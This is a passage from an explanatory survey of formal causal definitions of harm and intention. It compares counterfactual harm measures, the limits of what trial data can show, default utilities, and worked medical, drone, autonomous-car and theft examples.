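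| Patient | Share | Untreated | Treatment 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40% | recovers | recovers | none |
| Robust, allergic | 10% | recovers | dies | harm |
| Not robust, not allergic | 40% | dies | recovers | benefit |
| Not robust, allergic | 10% | dies | dies | none |

The expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.1 and its expected benefit is 0.4. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, since every robust patient still recovers. Its expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, from the patients who are neither robust nor resistant. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is the rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 80%.

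The formula also applies to a particular death. A patient who died after treatment 2 must have been allergic, and half of allergic patients are robust, so the harm is 0.5. A patient who died after treatment 1 cannot have been robust, so the harm is 0.

To make an agent take the difference into account, Richens and colleagues replace the utility U with a harm-penalized utility, U − λh, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and no treatment scores 0.5. By the identity, the agent accepts one more unit of expected harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit, or two units when λ = 1.

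The ranking depends on the default. If we use treatment 2 as the default because it is the hospital's standard treatment, it does no harm compared with itself. Treatment 1 now harms the patients who die on it but would have recovered on treatment 2. They make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of all patients, so with λ = 1 treatment 1 scores 0.64 against 0.8 for treatment 2, and the agent switches to the treatment that kills people with allergies. Richens and colleagues say that the practitioner has to choose the default, just as somebody has to choose what the control group receives in a clinical trial. They would choose no treatment here even if guidelines prescribed treatment 2, because the usual question about a drug is how it compares with not taking it. That seems right for this case, but it is a judgment about which question to ask, and the model doesn't determine it.

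### What trial data leave open

A perfect trial of the two treatments would show that 80% of patients recover with either treatment and 50% recover without treatment. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) set out the bounds that such figures place on benefit and harm. The share of patients who benefit from a treatment is at least the difference between the two recovery rates, here 0.3, and at most the smaller of the recovery rate with treatment and the death rate without it, here 0.5. The share harmed is the share who benefit minus 0.3, so it lies between 0 and 0.2.

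This range is the same for both treatments, so the trial cannot be used to distinguish them. For treatment 2, harm is 0 if the allergic patients are all people who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if they are all robust. The figure of 0.1 comes from assuming that allergy and robustness are independent. No trial of the treatment could check this assumption directly, because nobody can both take a treatment and go without it. The range shrinks to a single number only if the outcome is certain for treated patients or for untreated ones, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs".

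When nobody knows the causal model, Richens and colleagues suggest using the greatest harm consistent with the data. The agent then never underestimates harm, but the method gives both treatments a harm of 0.2 and so loses the distinction between them that motivated the definition. With λ = 2, each treatment would score 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 for no treatment, so the agent would withhold both, even treatment 1, which harms nobody. If the agent used the middle of the range of possible harms, each treatment would score 0.6 and it would treat. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, object that several well-known rules for such cases can lead to different decisions however much data we collect, and that the choice among them is subjective.

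### Harm aversion and risk aversion

Richens and colleagues use the example of an investment assistant to test whether ordinary caution could replace counterfactuals. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can multiply the investment by any K from 0 to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

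An assistant that maximizes the expected return picks K = 20. A risk-averse assistant maximizes the mean minus λ times the variance. For small λ it multiplies the investment by a K that shrinks as λ grows, reaching 1.6 at λ = 0.003125. For larger λ it cancels the investment. It never makes the clever trade, although Alice would be $10 better off in every case, because the trade doesn't reduce the market's variance and the assistant penalizes its own action for that variance.

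A harm-averse assistant never cancels, since the clever trade pays more and does no harm. But it isn't cautious in the ordinary sense. Multiplying Alice's investment by 20 has an expected harm of about $158, which is small next to an expected return of $2,000, so the assistant chooses this whenever λ is below about 11.9. Alice then has a chance of about 16% of losing money, and if she does, she loses 20 times as much as she would have without the assistant's help.

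### A theorem about changed environments

Designers could also try to build the aversion into an ordinary reward, for example by scoring deaths after treatment 2 lower than deaths after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues argue that no such reward is reliable. They call an objective factual if it is the expected value of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, the context and the actual outcome. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if some policy that maximizes it takes such an action.

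The harm-penalized utility is never strictly harmful when λ is above 0, because switching to the less harmful action would raise the score. Theorem 4 states that for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise would make the objective strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change. Apart from the absence of hidden common causes, its main assumption is that outcomes matter enough to the person. For the default and two other actions, the best outcome of each must be better than the worst outcome of either of the others.

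The proof relies on the fact that trial data do not determine expected harm. Suppose that two drugs both have a recovery rate of 80% in each of two environments. Drug P has an expected harm of 0.1 in both environments, while Drug Q has an expected harm of 0 in the first and 0.2 in the second. A factual objective depends only on how often each outcome follows each action, so it must rank the drugs the same way in both environments. If it ranks Q higher, it is strictly harmful in the second environment, and if it ranks P higher, it is strictly harmful in the first. If it ranks them equally, a maximizing policy may choose either drug, so the objective is strictly harmful in both.

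As worded, the theorem fails for an agent whose only objective is to take the default action. That agent never does anything strictly harmful, since the default does no harm compared with itself. The proof avoids this case by restricting the agent's options. A companion theorem covers agents that maximize the person's own expected utility. Its harmful cases are all exact ties, because no action has higher expected utility than the one the agent chose. Both theorems show that a bad environment exists, but not how likely an agent is to meet one.

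### The size of the effect for a real drug

Richens and colleagues also apply their measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a dose–response model from a meta-analysis of randomized trials. Utility is the improvement on a standard symptom scale, and the default is a dose of zero. The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose enough to halve the expected harm reduces the average improvement by 0.2%, and lowering it enough to cut the harm by 90% reduces the improvement by 2%.

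This example doesn't support their conclusion that ignoring harm will often lead to extreme harm. With the parameters they list, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10.4 points. A 90% cut in harm is therefore tiny in absolute terms, which is also why λ had to be so large to change the dose by 2 mg. The calculation also assumes that chance variation unrelated to the dose would have been the same for each patient with and without the drug. The data cannot confirm this, for the same reason that they cannot confirm that allergy and robustness are independent.

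### Limiting harm in decision support

A system that helps people on average can harm some of them by restricting their choices. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study systems in which a classifier narrows the set of possible labels for an image and a human expert must choose from those that remain. Harm occurs when an expert using the system mislabels an image they would have labeled correctly without it.

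Straitouri and colleagues reverse the comparison that Richens and colleagues make. In the original formula, we would observe an expert using the system and ask what the same expert would have answered alone. Straitouri and colleagues observe experts working alone and ask what those experts would have answered with the system, so they can identify a harmful system without deploying it. Averaged over all cases, both comparisons give the same number, the probability that an expert is right alone and wrong with the system.

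That probability concerns two answers by the same expert to the same question, so it isn't identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it without further assumptions. Straitouri and colleagues offer two:

- Counterfactual monotonicity: as long as the right label is in the set, removing other labels never turns an expert's right answer into a wrong one. Harm then occurs exactly when the expert would have been right alone and the set omits the right label. We can count such cases from experts' unaided answers, but no experiment can test the assumption.
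- Interventional monotonicity: as long as the right label is in the set, removing other labels never lowers the probability of a right answer. An experiment can test this, but it gives only a range for the harm. The count from the stronger assumption becomes the lower limit. The upper limit adds every case in which the expert is wrong alone and the set includes the right label.

The upper limit has an extra term because, when the right label is in the set, experts can be wrong no more often with the system than alone. Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap between the limits is often large.

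Under the stronger assumption, a designer can keep average harm below a chosen cap. The designer collects n cases that experts answered alone, counts the k cases in which a given system would have done harm, and accepts the system only if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the cap. With 199 cases and a cap of 5%, the designer accepts the system only if it would have done harm in at most nine.

Straitouri and colleagues tried this on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. They used a set of 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people, from which they removed answers about the noisiest images, and a set of 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used such a system. Every system that removed any labels did some harm, and more accurate systems did more. The most accurate systems exceeded a 1% cap on harm. These harm figures depend on an untestable assumption, and the experiments cover only one kind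 of task.

### Should an unobservable outcome guide treatment?

In medical statistics, people disagree about whether to make decisions this way at all. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl have proposed assessing a treatment by how likely it is to benefit a patient and how likely it is to harm one. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They think a doctor should give whichever treatment has the higher recovery rate among patients with the same known characteristics. No other rule that uses the same information produces more recoveries, so a rule that gives different advice leads to more deaths.

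Suppose that treatment 2 killed only 15% of patients and cured 85%. Its expected harm would be 0.075, and with λ = 1 it would score 0.775, less than the 0.8 for treatment 1. A harm-averse agent would choose treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred would die than under treatment 2. Supporters of harm aversion can answer that a death the doctor causes is worse than one the doctor fails to prevent. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that, except in extreme circumstances, no patient will ever know which kind of death it was, so nobody can check from outcomes whether such a policy achieved its aim.

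Dawid and Senn also doubt that a patient has a definite outcome under the treatment not given. They think this idea makes sense only if the present state of the universe fully determines the future, and is hard to interpret even then. A structural causal model has the assumption of a definite outcome built in, because a setting fixes the outcome under every action.

Sarvet and Stensrud describe an alternative, interventionist harm, which needs no such assumption. A doctor does interventionist harm by giving a treatment that has a lower expected utility than no treatment for patients with the same relevant features. Neither treatment 1 nor treatment 2 does harm in this sense. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that this definition fits medical ethics better, since a doctor who picks either of two treatments with equal results in trials has met the standard of due care. Richens and colleagues say that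 doctors systematically favour treatments like treatment 1, but cite no study of doctors' choices.

Mueller and Pearl's reply relies on an example, which Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, rework. In a trial of a drug for a deadly disease, men survive more often with the drug than without it, and the trial alone is consistent with no harm. Adding data on men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug shows that it would kill 21% of men who would otherwise have lived. Mueller and Pearl took this to show that decision-makers need counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that the new data contain a fact that anyone can use, namely what each man would have chosen. Their figures imply the following survival rates:

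| Men | Share | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Would refuse it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 49% | 21% |

An ordinary comparison of averages within each group shows that the drug is bad for the men who would refuse it. Treating only the men who want the drug saves 70% of all men, compared with 49% if everybody takes it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, in general, when both kinds of data are available, the lowest possible probability of counterfactual harm is above 0 exactly when the drug provably raises the average death rate among those who would choose it or among those who would refuse it.

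This answers Mueller and Pearl's example, but the theorem covers only whether the data prove that some harm occurs. With trial data alone, the lowest possible harm for treatment 2 is 0, so neither method detects harm. Someone who prefers treatment 1 because of a causal model still disagrees with someone who looks only at recovery rates.

Another objection is that such preferences are incoherent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes a case by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which a player must choose between two games of Russian roulette, one fatal with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. The player scores 1 point for surviving the 1/6 game when the 1/7 game would have been fatal, and half a point for surviving the 1/7 game when the 1/6 game would have been fatal. If the two results are independent,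 the expected scores are 5/42 for the 1/6 game and 3/42 for the 1/7 game, so the player picks the more dangerous game.

Koch and colleagues reply that the problem is the scoring, not the use of counterfactuals. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release people before trial or impose bail, where 5/6 of those released and 6/7 of those on bail would avoid rearrest. A judge might reasonably prefer release, because bail would lead to the rearrest of some people who would have avoided it if released. The example is weaker than it looks because, as Koch and colleagues note, an ordinary utility function that subtracts a large enough fixed penalty for imposing bail also favors release. A judge who dislikes detention itself could use that function without considering counterfactuals.

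Their main result is that preferences based on counterfactuals satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility when we define them over complete descriptions of what would happen under each option. If we define them over actual outcomes alone, they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen when the comparison is with the other available options. The harm-penalized utility avoids such circles as long as the default stays the same, because each action then has a single score.

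A coherent definition of harm does not make harm measurable. For treatments with two possible outcomes, Sarvet and Stensrud give a condition under which trial averages are enough to choose the best option. The condition concerns the gain in utility from treating each of four kinds of patient. The gains for a patient whom the treatment would kill and one whom it would save must add up to the same total as the gains for a patient who would live either way and one who would die either way. Under the harm-penalized utility, the four gains are −(1 + λ), 1, 0 and 0, so the condition holds only if λ = 0. Koch and colleagues cite a proof that trial data do not determine expected values for any wider class of counterfactual utilities. Even a slight aversion to harm therefore requires information that a trial cannot provide, unless the outcome under one of the options is certain.

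## Harm when the outcome would have happened anyway

The harm formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero whenever the default action would have left the person just as badly off. It therefore fails in cases of preemption, as the but-for test does. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that mistakes a refugee camp for a rebel base and bombs it, killing all the refugees. The rebels, camped nearby, were about to attack the refugees and would have killed them all.

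Let B be 1 if the drone bombs the camp, R be 1 if the rebels are ready to attack, K be 1 if the rebels kill the refugees, and D be 1 if the refugees die:

- K = min(R, 1 − B)
- D = max(B, K)

In the actual case, B and R are both 1, so K = 0 and D = 1. Suppose survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, and the default is not to bomb. If we set B to 0, K becomes 1 and the refugees die anyway. The harm is therefore max(0, 0 − 0) = 0, even though the drone surely harmed the people it killed.

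In 2012, the philosopher Ben Bradley wrote that the counterfactual comparative account has two very serious problems, preemption and its failure to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. If Alice thinks of giving Bob her golf clubs and then keeps them, Bob is worse off than if she had given them to him, but she has not harmed him. Some omissions do seem harmful, though, such as promising to water a neighbour's plants and then letting them die.

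People also disagree about which baseline to compare an outcome with. When a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain, some call this a harm and others do not. In another case, a hospital uses a system that is better than doctors at finding brain tumours, but it misses one that surgeons could have removed, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a doctor would have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant.

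### Harm along chosen paths

Richens and colleagues handle omissions by choosing a default action and measuring harm against it. Alice has no duty to give Bob her golf clubs, so the default is that she keeps them, and keeping them does not harm him. If she were a clerk in a golf shop and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him.

The generalized formula for preemption lets the modeller choose which arrows in the diagram transmit the change when we switch to the default action. The other arrows still transmit the values their source variables actually had.

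They apply this to a theft. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she had not, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Let A and E be 1 if Alice and Eve rob Bob, and let C be 1 if he still has his clubs:

- E = 1 − A
- C = 1 − max(A, E)

The actual values are A = 1, E = 0 and C = 0. If we set A to 0, E becomes 1 and Bob loses his clubs anyway, so the total harm is 0. If we exclude the arrow from A to E when we do this, E stays at 0 and Bob keeps his clubs. With a utility of 1 for having them, the direct harm is 1. In the drone case, if we exclude the arrow from B to K, the rebels do not attack and the refugees live, so the direct harm is also 1.

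The modeller has to decide when to exclude an arrow, and Richens and colleagues show that the modeller cannot do this from the equations alone. In one story, Bob has $2 and Eve is about to steal it all. Alice steals $1 first, which makes it impossible for Eve to rob him. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly. Both stories have the same model, in which Bob's outcome is 2 if neither woman acts, 1 if Alice does, and 0 if only Eve does.

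Without Alice's action, Eve would have acted and the outcome would have been 0, so the total harm is 0. If we exclude the effect of Alice's action on Eve, the outcome without it would have been 2, so the direct harm is 1. Richens and colleagues think that the thief harmed Bob and that the shooter, in the morally relevant sense, did not. They therefore use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, reasoning that Alice fired because of what Eve would otherwise have done. But the thief also acted when she did because of Eve. The difference is that the shooter wanted to spare Bob something worse, and neither model has a variable for that motive.

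### A cause, a contrast and a default utility

Beckers and colleagues define harm using actual causation instead of chosen paths, and a default utility instead of a default action. Their model has a variable O for the outcome, a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 for each outcome o, and a default utility d. An outcome can count as harm when its utility is below d.

They take the modified definition of causation and make its comparisons explicit, which philosophers call contrastive causation. X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′ if two things are true. X = x and O = o both happened, and O would have been o′ if we had set X to x′ while holding some other variables at their actual values. As in AC3, X may not have unnecessary parts. X = x then harms a person if, for some alternative x′:

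- H1: u(o) < d.
- H2: X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, for some o′ with u(o) < u(o′).

It strictly harms the person if, for the same x′, a third condition holds:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would have happened under x′ with nothing held fixed.

H2 is close to a definition that Bontly proposed in 2016. H1 distinguishes harm from failure to benefit. Bob is not entitled to Alice's golf clubs, so his default utility is that of having no clubs, and his actual utility is not below it. By the same reasoning, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect one, but not in a European country where they do not.

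H2 is needed because the default may be impossible to achieve. If surgery can give a patient only temporary relief, a successful operation leaves the patient below the default of good health. But no alternative would have been better, so the operation does no harm.

If the default in the drone case is that the refugees live, H1 holds because they died. If we hold K at its actual value of 0 and set B to 0, they survive, so H2 holds. If K is not held fixed, the rebels would have killed them without the bombing. That is no worse than what happened, so H3 also holds, and the drone strictly harmed them.

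This result depends on the order of events. If the rebels' shells and the drone's bomb instead land at the same moment, and either would have killed everyone, then D = max(B, R), and no variable can be held fixed to make the deaths depend on the bomb alone. The bomb and the shells together harm the refugees, but neither does so by itself, just as the lightning alone did not cause the forest fire under the modified definition. Path-specific harm is also zero, whichever arrows we exclude, because the shelling does not depend on the drone. Beckers and colleagues can still reply that most of their analysis also works with other definitions of causation, some of which count the bomb as a cause.

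### The car that hit the fence

An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It could alert Bob, the driver, but the system allows him 10 seconds to react and the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. Hitting the stationary car would have hurt him much worse. Bob says that the autonomous car harmed him, and that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him.

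The outcome O is 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if the fence injures him, and 0 if a collision injures him. The utility of each outcome equals its value of O. F is 1 if the car steers into the fence and 0 if it does nothing. Hitting the fence prevents the collision, so the collision variable is 0 in the actual case.

We compare hitting the fence with doing nothing, and take Bob being unhurt as the default. If we set F to 0 and hold the collision at 0, he is unhurt, so H1 and H2 hold and the car harmed him. But he would have been worse off if the car had actually done nothing, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. Beckers and colleagues point out that in such cases the alternative would always have been a strict harm, which the manufacturer can offer as a justification.

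Bob adds a third value, F = 2, for alerting him. If he is right about his driving, the verdict changes to strict harm.

| Compared with | Default utility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 1 | harm, but not strict harm |
| Alerting Bob, who swerves in time | 1 | strict harm |
| Alerting Bob, who reacts too late and hits the car | 1 | harm, but not strict harm |
| Any of these | 0.5 | no harm |

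Part of the dispute is therefore factual, since an engineer could test whether drivers manage such a manoeuvre in 8 seconds. No such test could settle the choice of default. A manufacturer might argue that the default should be 0.5 because nobody in Bob's position could expect to do better, but the definition gives no reason to accept or reject that argument.

The first verdict is also disputed. The philosophers Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg say that a case with the same structure involves no harm. In the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) reply that these philosophers never define causation, so nobody can reconstruct how they reached their verdict.

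### Objections from both sides

Beckers and colleagues' main objection to default actions is that an agent who takes the default can never count as doing harm. A doctor prescribes a standard, reliable drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the standard drug is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply, as they did for treatment 2, that the right baseline is no treatment. In the journal version, Beckers and colleagues ask what makes one baseline legitimate and another not, and they raise the same question about the choice of paths. The question is fair, but it also applies to default utilities, and they decline to give a general recipe for choosing those.

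Richens and colleagues reply with counterexamples of their own. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to save him, but two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier. Under the definition they are challenging, the officer's decision therefore strictly harmed the soldier, although he would have died either way.

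This case has the same structure as the railway switch, with the sharpshooters in the role of the tracks. The journal version describes a similar case, in which an officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot, and one of them is a spy who does the opposite of what he is told. Beckers and colleagues accept that blaming the officer for the death sounds far less plausible if he gave no order. They set the case aside as a problem for theories of causation in general. It is, but they also claim credit when the same theory of causation handles preemption, so the theory's failures should count against their definition of harm too.

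They even present a case of this type as a success. A woman must choose which of two children will live, and she chooses the first. If we hold fixed that the first child lives and suppose that she chose the second instead, both children live. Her choice therefore strictly harmed her, and by symmetry the other choice would have too, but both conclusions depend on a comparison with an outcome that was never available.

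In another counterexample, Alice keeps her golf clubs, as she is entitled to, instead of giving them to Bob. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Eve counts as harming Bob only if his default is that nobody robs him, but with that default Alice counts as harming him too. Beckers and colleagues accept that Alice harmed Bob but say she is not to blame. They regard harm as morally neutral, since forest fires also do harm.

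A drawback of this answer is that a default utility belongs to the victim's situation, so it cannot distinguish between people who had different duties. Suppose that either of two neighbours could have saved the plants by watering them, and only one had promised to. Each omission is a but-for cause of the plants' death, and the owner's default utility is the same in both comparisons, so the definition implies that both neighbours harmed the owner. With default actions, only the neighbour who broke the promise would count as having harmed the owner. A normality ranking might distinguish between the neighbours, as it did for the hospital with 100 doctors, but the definition does not include one.

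In a third case, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up at his default, so H1 fails and, under the definition, Alice did not harm him. Richens and colleagues object that theft is harmful whether or not somebody else repays the victim. Beckers and colleagues answer that this makes sense only if harm means something like blame. Neither side considers when to measure the outcome. If we measure it before Eve steps in, Bob is below his default and the theft counts as harm under the definition, as Richens and colleagues think it should.

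### Harm as a number

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts of harm. If X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, the harm relative to that contrast is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

and the harm done by X = x is the largest such value over all contrasts. The car did Bob a harm of 0.5 if the default is 1, but only 0.1 if the default is 0.6. An expanded version, which appeared after Halpern's death in February 2026, replaces the default with an interval. Utilities below the interval are harms and utilities above it are benefits. If guests at a child's birthday usually spend between $15 and $20 on a present, a guest who spends $17 neither harms nor benefits the child.

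Beckers and colleagues take recovery as the default and compare each option with all the others. Their numbers differ from those of Richens and colleagues, even for the two treatments with equal recovery rates. Everyone who dies on treatment 2 dies of it, so its harm is 0.2. Of the 20% who die on treatment 1, four fifths would have recovered on treatment 2, so its harm is 0.16. On the same assumptions, we calculate the harm of treating nobody as 0.46, because half of all patients would die and 92% of those would have recovered on at least one of the two treatments.

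| Option | Richens and colleagues, compared with no treatment | Beckers and colleagues, default of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0.46 |

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and so would prefer treating nobody to giving treatment 2. That follows if the doctor only minimizes harm. Under the harm-penalized utility, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the doctor withholds treatment 2 only if λ is above 3.

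Richens and colleagues object in turn that doctors would call treatment 1 less effective for some patients, not harmful to them. The harm figure of 0.16 for treatment 1 also depends on which other treatments are available. It would fall to 0 if the hospital ran out of treatment 2, even though treatment 1 would affect patients in the same way.

Comparing options only in pairs has its own difficulty. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, imagine three ways to treat latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

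- No treatment: outcome 1 for one sixth of patients, outcome 4 for the rest.
- Strong antibiotics: outcome 2 for half, outcome 5 for half.
- Weak antibiotics: outcome 3 for five sixths, outcome 6 for the rest.

A doctor choosing between no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics switches to a new option if it would help at least as many patients as it would harm. Assume each patient's results under the three options are independent. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help 58% of patients and harm 42%. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones also help 58% and harm 42%. The doctor therefore switches twice and ends up with a treatment worse than none, since weak antibiotics help 31% of patients and harm 69% compared with no treatment.

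The cycle arises because the doctor changes the baseline at each step and ignores how much better or worse the outcomes are. All three options have an average rank of 3.5. A fixed default action prevents such cycles. So does Beckers and colleagues' measure, which gives each option a single amount of harm for a given list of options.

Beckers and colleagues think that expected harm, the obvious measure when the outcome is uncertain, sometimes gives the wrong answer. In their example, a trip at the speed limit has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. They give a quick, safe trip a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9, and death −1,000,000. With a default utility of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the limit and 0.1 at the lower speed. A driverless car that minimizes expected harm should therefore slow down, but most people would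 rather buy one that drives at the limit.

To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues replace each probability with a weight, and give the chance of a fatal crash a weight of zero. Driving at the limit then does no harm. But they apply the weights before adding up harm across people, so driving at the limit would still do no harm over two million trips, even though we would expect one extra death. The weights describe how people feel about a single trip, so they seem a poor guide for a manufacturer that sets the speed of a whole fleet.

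### What a default utility can settle

Most of the disagreement about euthanasia is about the utilities, so Beckers and colleagues are only partly right to say that it is about the default. Suppose a doctor can either end a patient's life or leave the patient in pain. If the patient is better off dead, no alternative to ending the patient's life has a higher utility, so H2 fails and there is no harm, whatever the default is. The default matters only to people who think that the patient is worse off dead.

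They say the same about the missed tumour, but the hospital's argument is about which alternatives to consider. If a doctor's diagnosis is not among them, H2 fails. If it is, the hospital can avoid the verdict of harm only by setting the default no higher than the utility of death. Even the average result of its own policy would give a higher default.

In a third example, five patients will die without transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. *Quantifying Harm* takes the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health, and concludes that leaving Billy alone harms nobody. This conclusion follows only if the patients' default is death. If their default is to be alive, though ill, then leaving Billy alone harms all five, because they die and killing him would have saved them. By the paper's formula, killing Billy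 would then do less total harm, unless we add a penalty for concentrating harm on one person. The paper proposes such a penalty but leaves its size to the modeller.

So the default can record a moral judgment that somebody has already made, but it does not help us make one. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a feature, and it may be one in court, where each side has to state and defend its default. They also cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues, in which people chose differently when told they were in a low-value or a high-value context, although the possible payoffs and their probabilities were the same. These results fit the idea that people judge outcomes against a default that varies with the context, but they also fit Rigoli and colleagues' own explanation, that the context changes the utilities themselves. The results cannot show which default is right.

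*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) presents the default-utility definition as a way to represent harm in a safety specification, an exact statement of what an AI system must not do. Such a specification has to fix the default before the system acts, so finding out afterwards where people disagree is not enough.

### Should we drop the notion of harm?

Bradley concluded from the counterexamples that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with less problematic notions. Beckers and colleagues reply that earlier definitions failed because they left causation undefined, and that a formal definition handles the two serious problems he raised. Their definition gives the usual verdicts on his examples, but it needs a separate default for each situation, and the cases of the drowning soldier and the unwatered plants closely resemble those it was meant to solve.

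Richens and colleagues end up closer to Bradley than to Beckers and colleagues. They say that whether Alice harmed Bob by shooting him has no unambiguous answer, because direct harm and total harm are different types of harm. Each type meets Bradley's demand for a well-behaved concept once the default action and the causal paths are specified. On this view, we can keep the word "harm" but should not expect it to have a single meaning.

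Lawmakers cannot easily do without the word "harm". The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act contained more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful", and stakeholders asked the Commission to define the term. Lawmakers could still follow Bradley in part by stating the comparison in each rule, for example that a diagnostic system harms a patient if it misses a tumour that a competent doctor would have found.

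Researchers who borrow these definitions sometimes simplify them in ways that bring the old problem back. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) cites Beckers and colleagues for the causal account of harm and adapts it to an AI agent's internal model. Its formula measures how the agent's own decision would have turned out in the cases where a baseline decision turned out well. No baseline turns out well for the refugees, so there are no such cases and the formula gives no value for the harm of the drone's bombing.

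## Defining what an agent intended

The same causal model fits both Alice's theft from Bob and her mercy shooting because it leaves out her motive. Definitions of intention include the motive through a test of whether the agent would still have acted if the outcome had been certain to happen anyway.

The law has several grades of intent. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, illustrates them with a plane owner who bombs his own plane for the insurance. He directly intends both the payout, which is his aim, and the explosion, which is a necessary means to it. Similarly, an English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt an official. In the plane example, the passengers' deaths are neither the owner's aim nor his means, but he knows they are virtually certain if the bomb goes off. Lawyers call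 this oblique intent, and in England it can be enough for murder. The causal definitions mostly concern direct intent.

### Affecting a variable, bringing about an outcome

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his action not affected it. This test fails when the agent has more than one reason to act. Louis plants a bomb at a table where two people are having lunch, and he gains 50 from each death. If either person were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so by this test he intends neither death.

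Their definition therefore considers sets of variables. The agent has a probability for each setting and a utility for each complete assignment of values. He intends to affect the variables O by doing a if O is contained in some set O′ such that, for some alternative a′ in a reference set,

E[u | a] ≤ E[u | a′, O′ ← o′ₐ]

and no smaller part of O′ will do. Here o′ₐ stands for the values that the variables in O′ would have had if the agent had done a. On the right-hand side, the agent does something else but still gets a's results for those variables. Planting the bomb gives Louis 100. Not planting it gives him 50 if we guarantee one death and 100 if we guarantee both, so he intends to affect both.

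An agent intends to bring about a particular outcome O = o only if he intends to affect O, o is a possible result of his action, and no other possible result for O has a higher expected utility. Under the last condition, a doctor whose patient dies in a risky operation did not intend the death, even though she meant to affect whether the patient lived.

An agent's intentions depend on the reference set, just as definitions of harm depend on the default action. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 (worth 5 to him) and impresses his girlfriend (worth 3). He turned down a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents (worth 2). Working itself is worth −1 to him. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this because the money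 is taken for granted in the second comparison.

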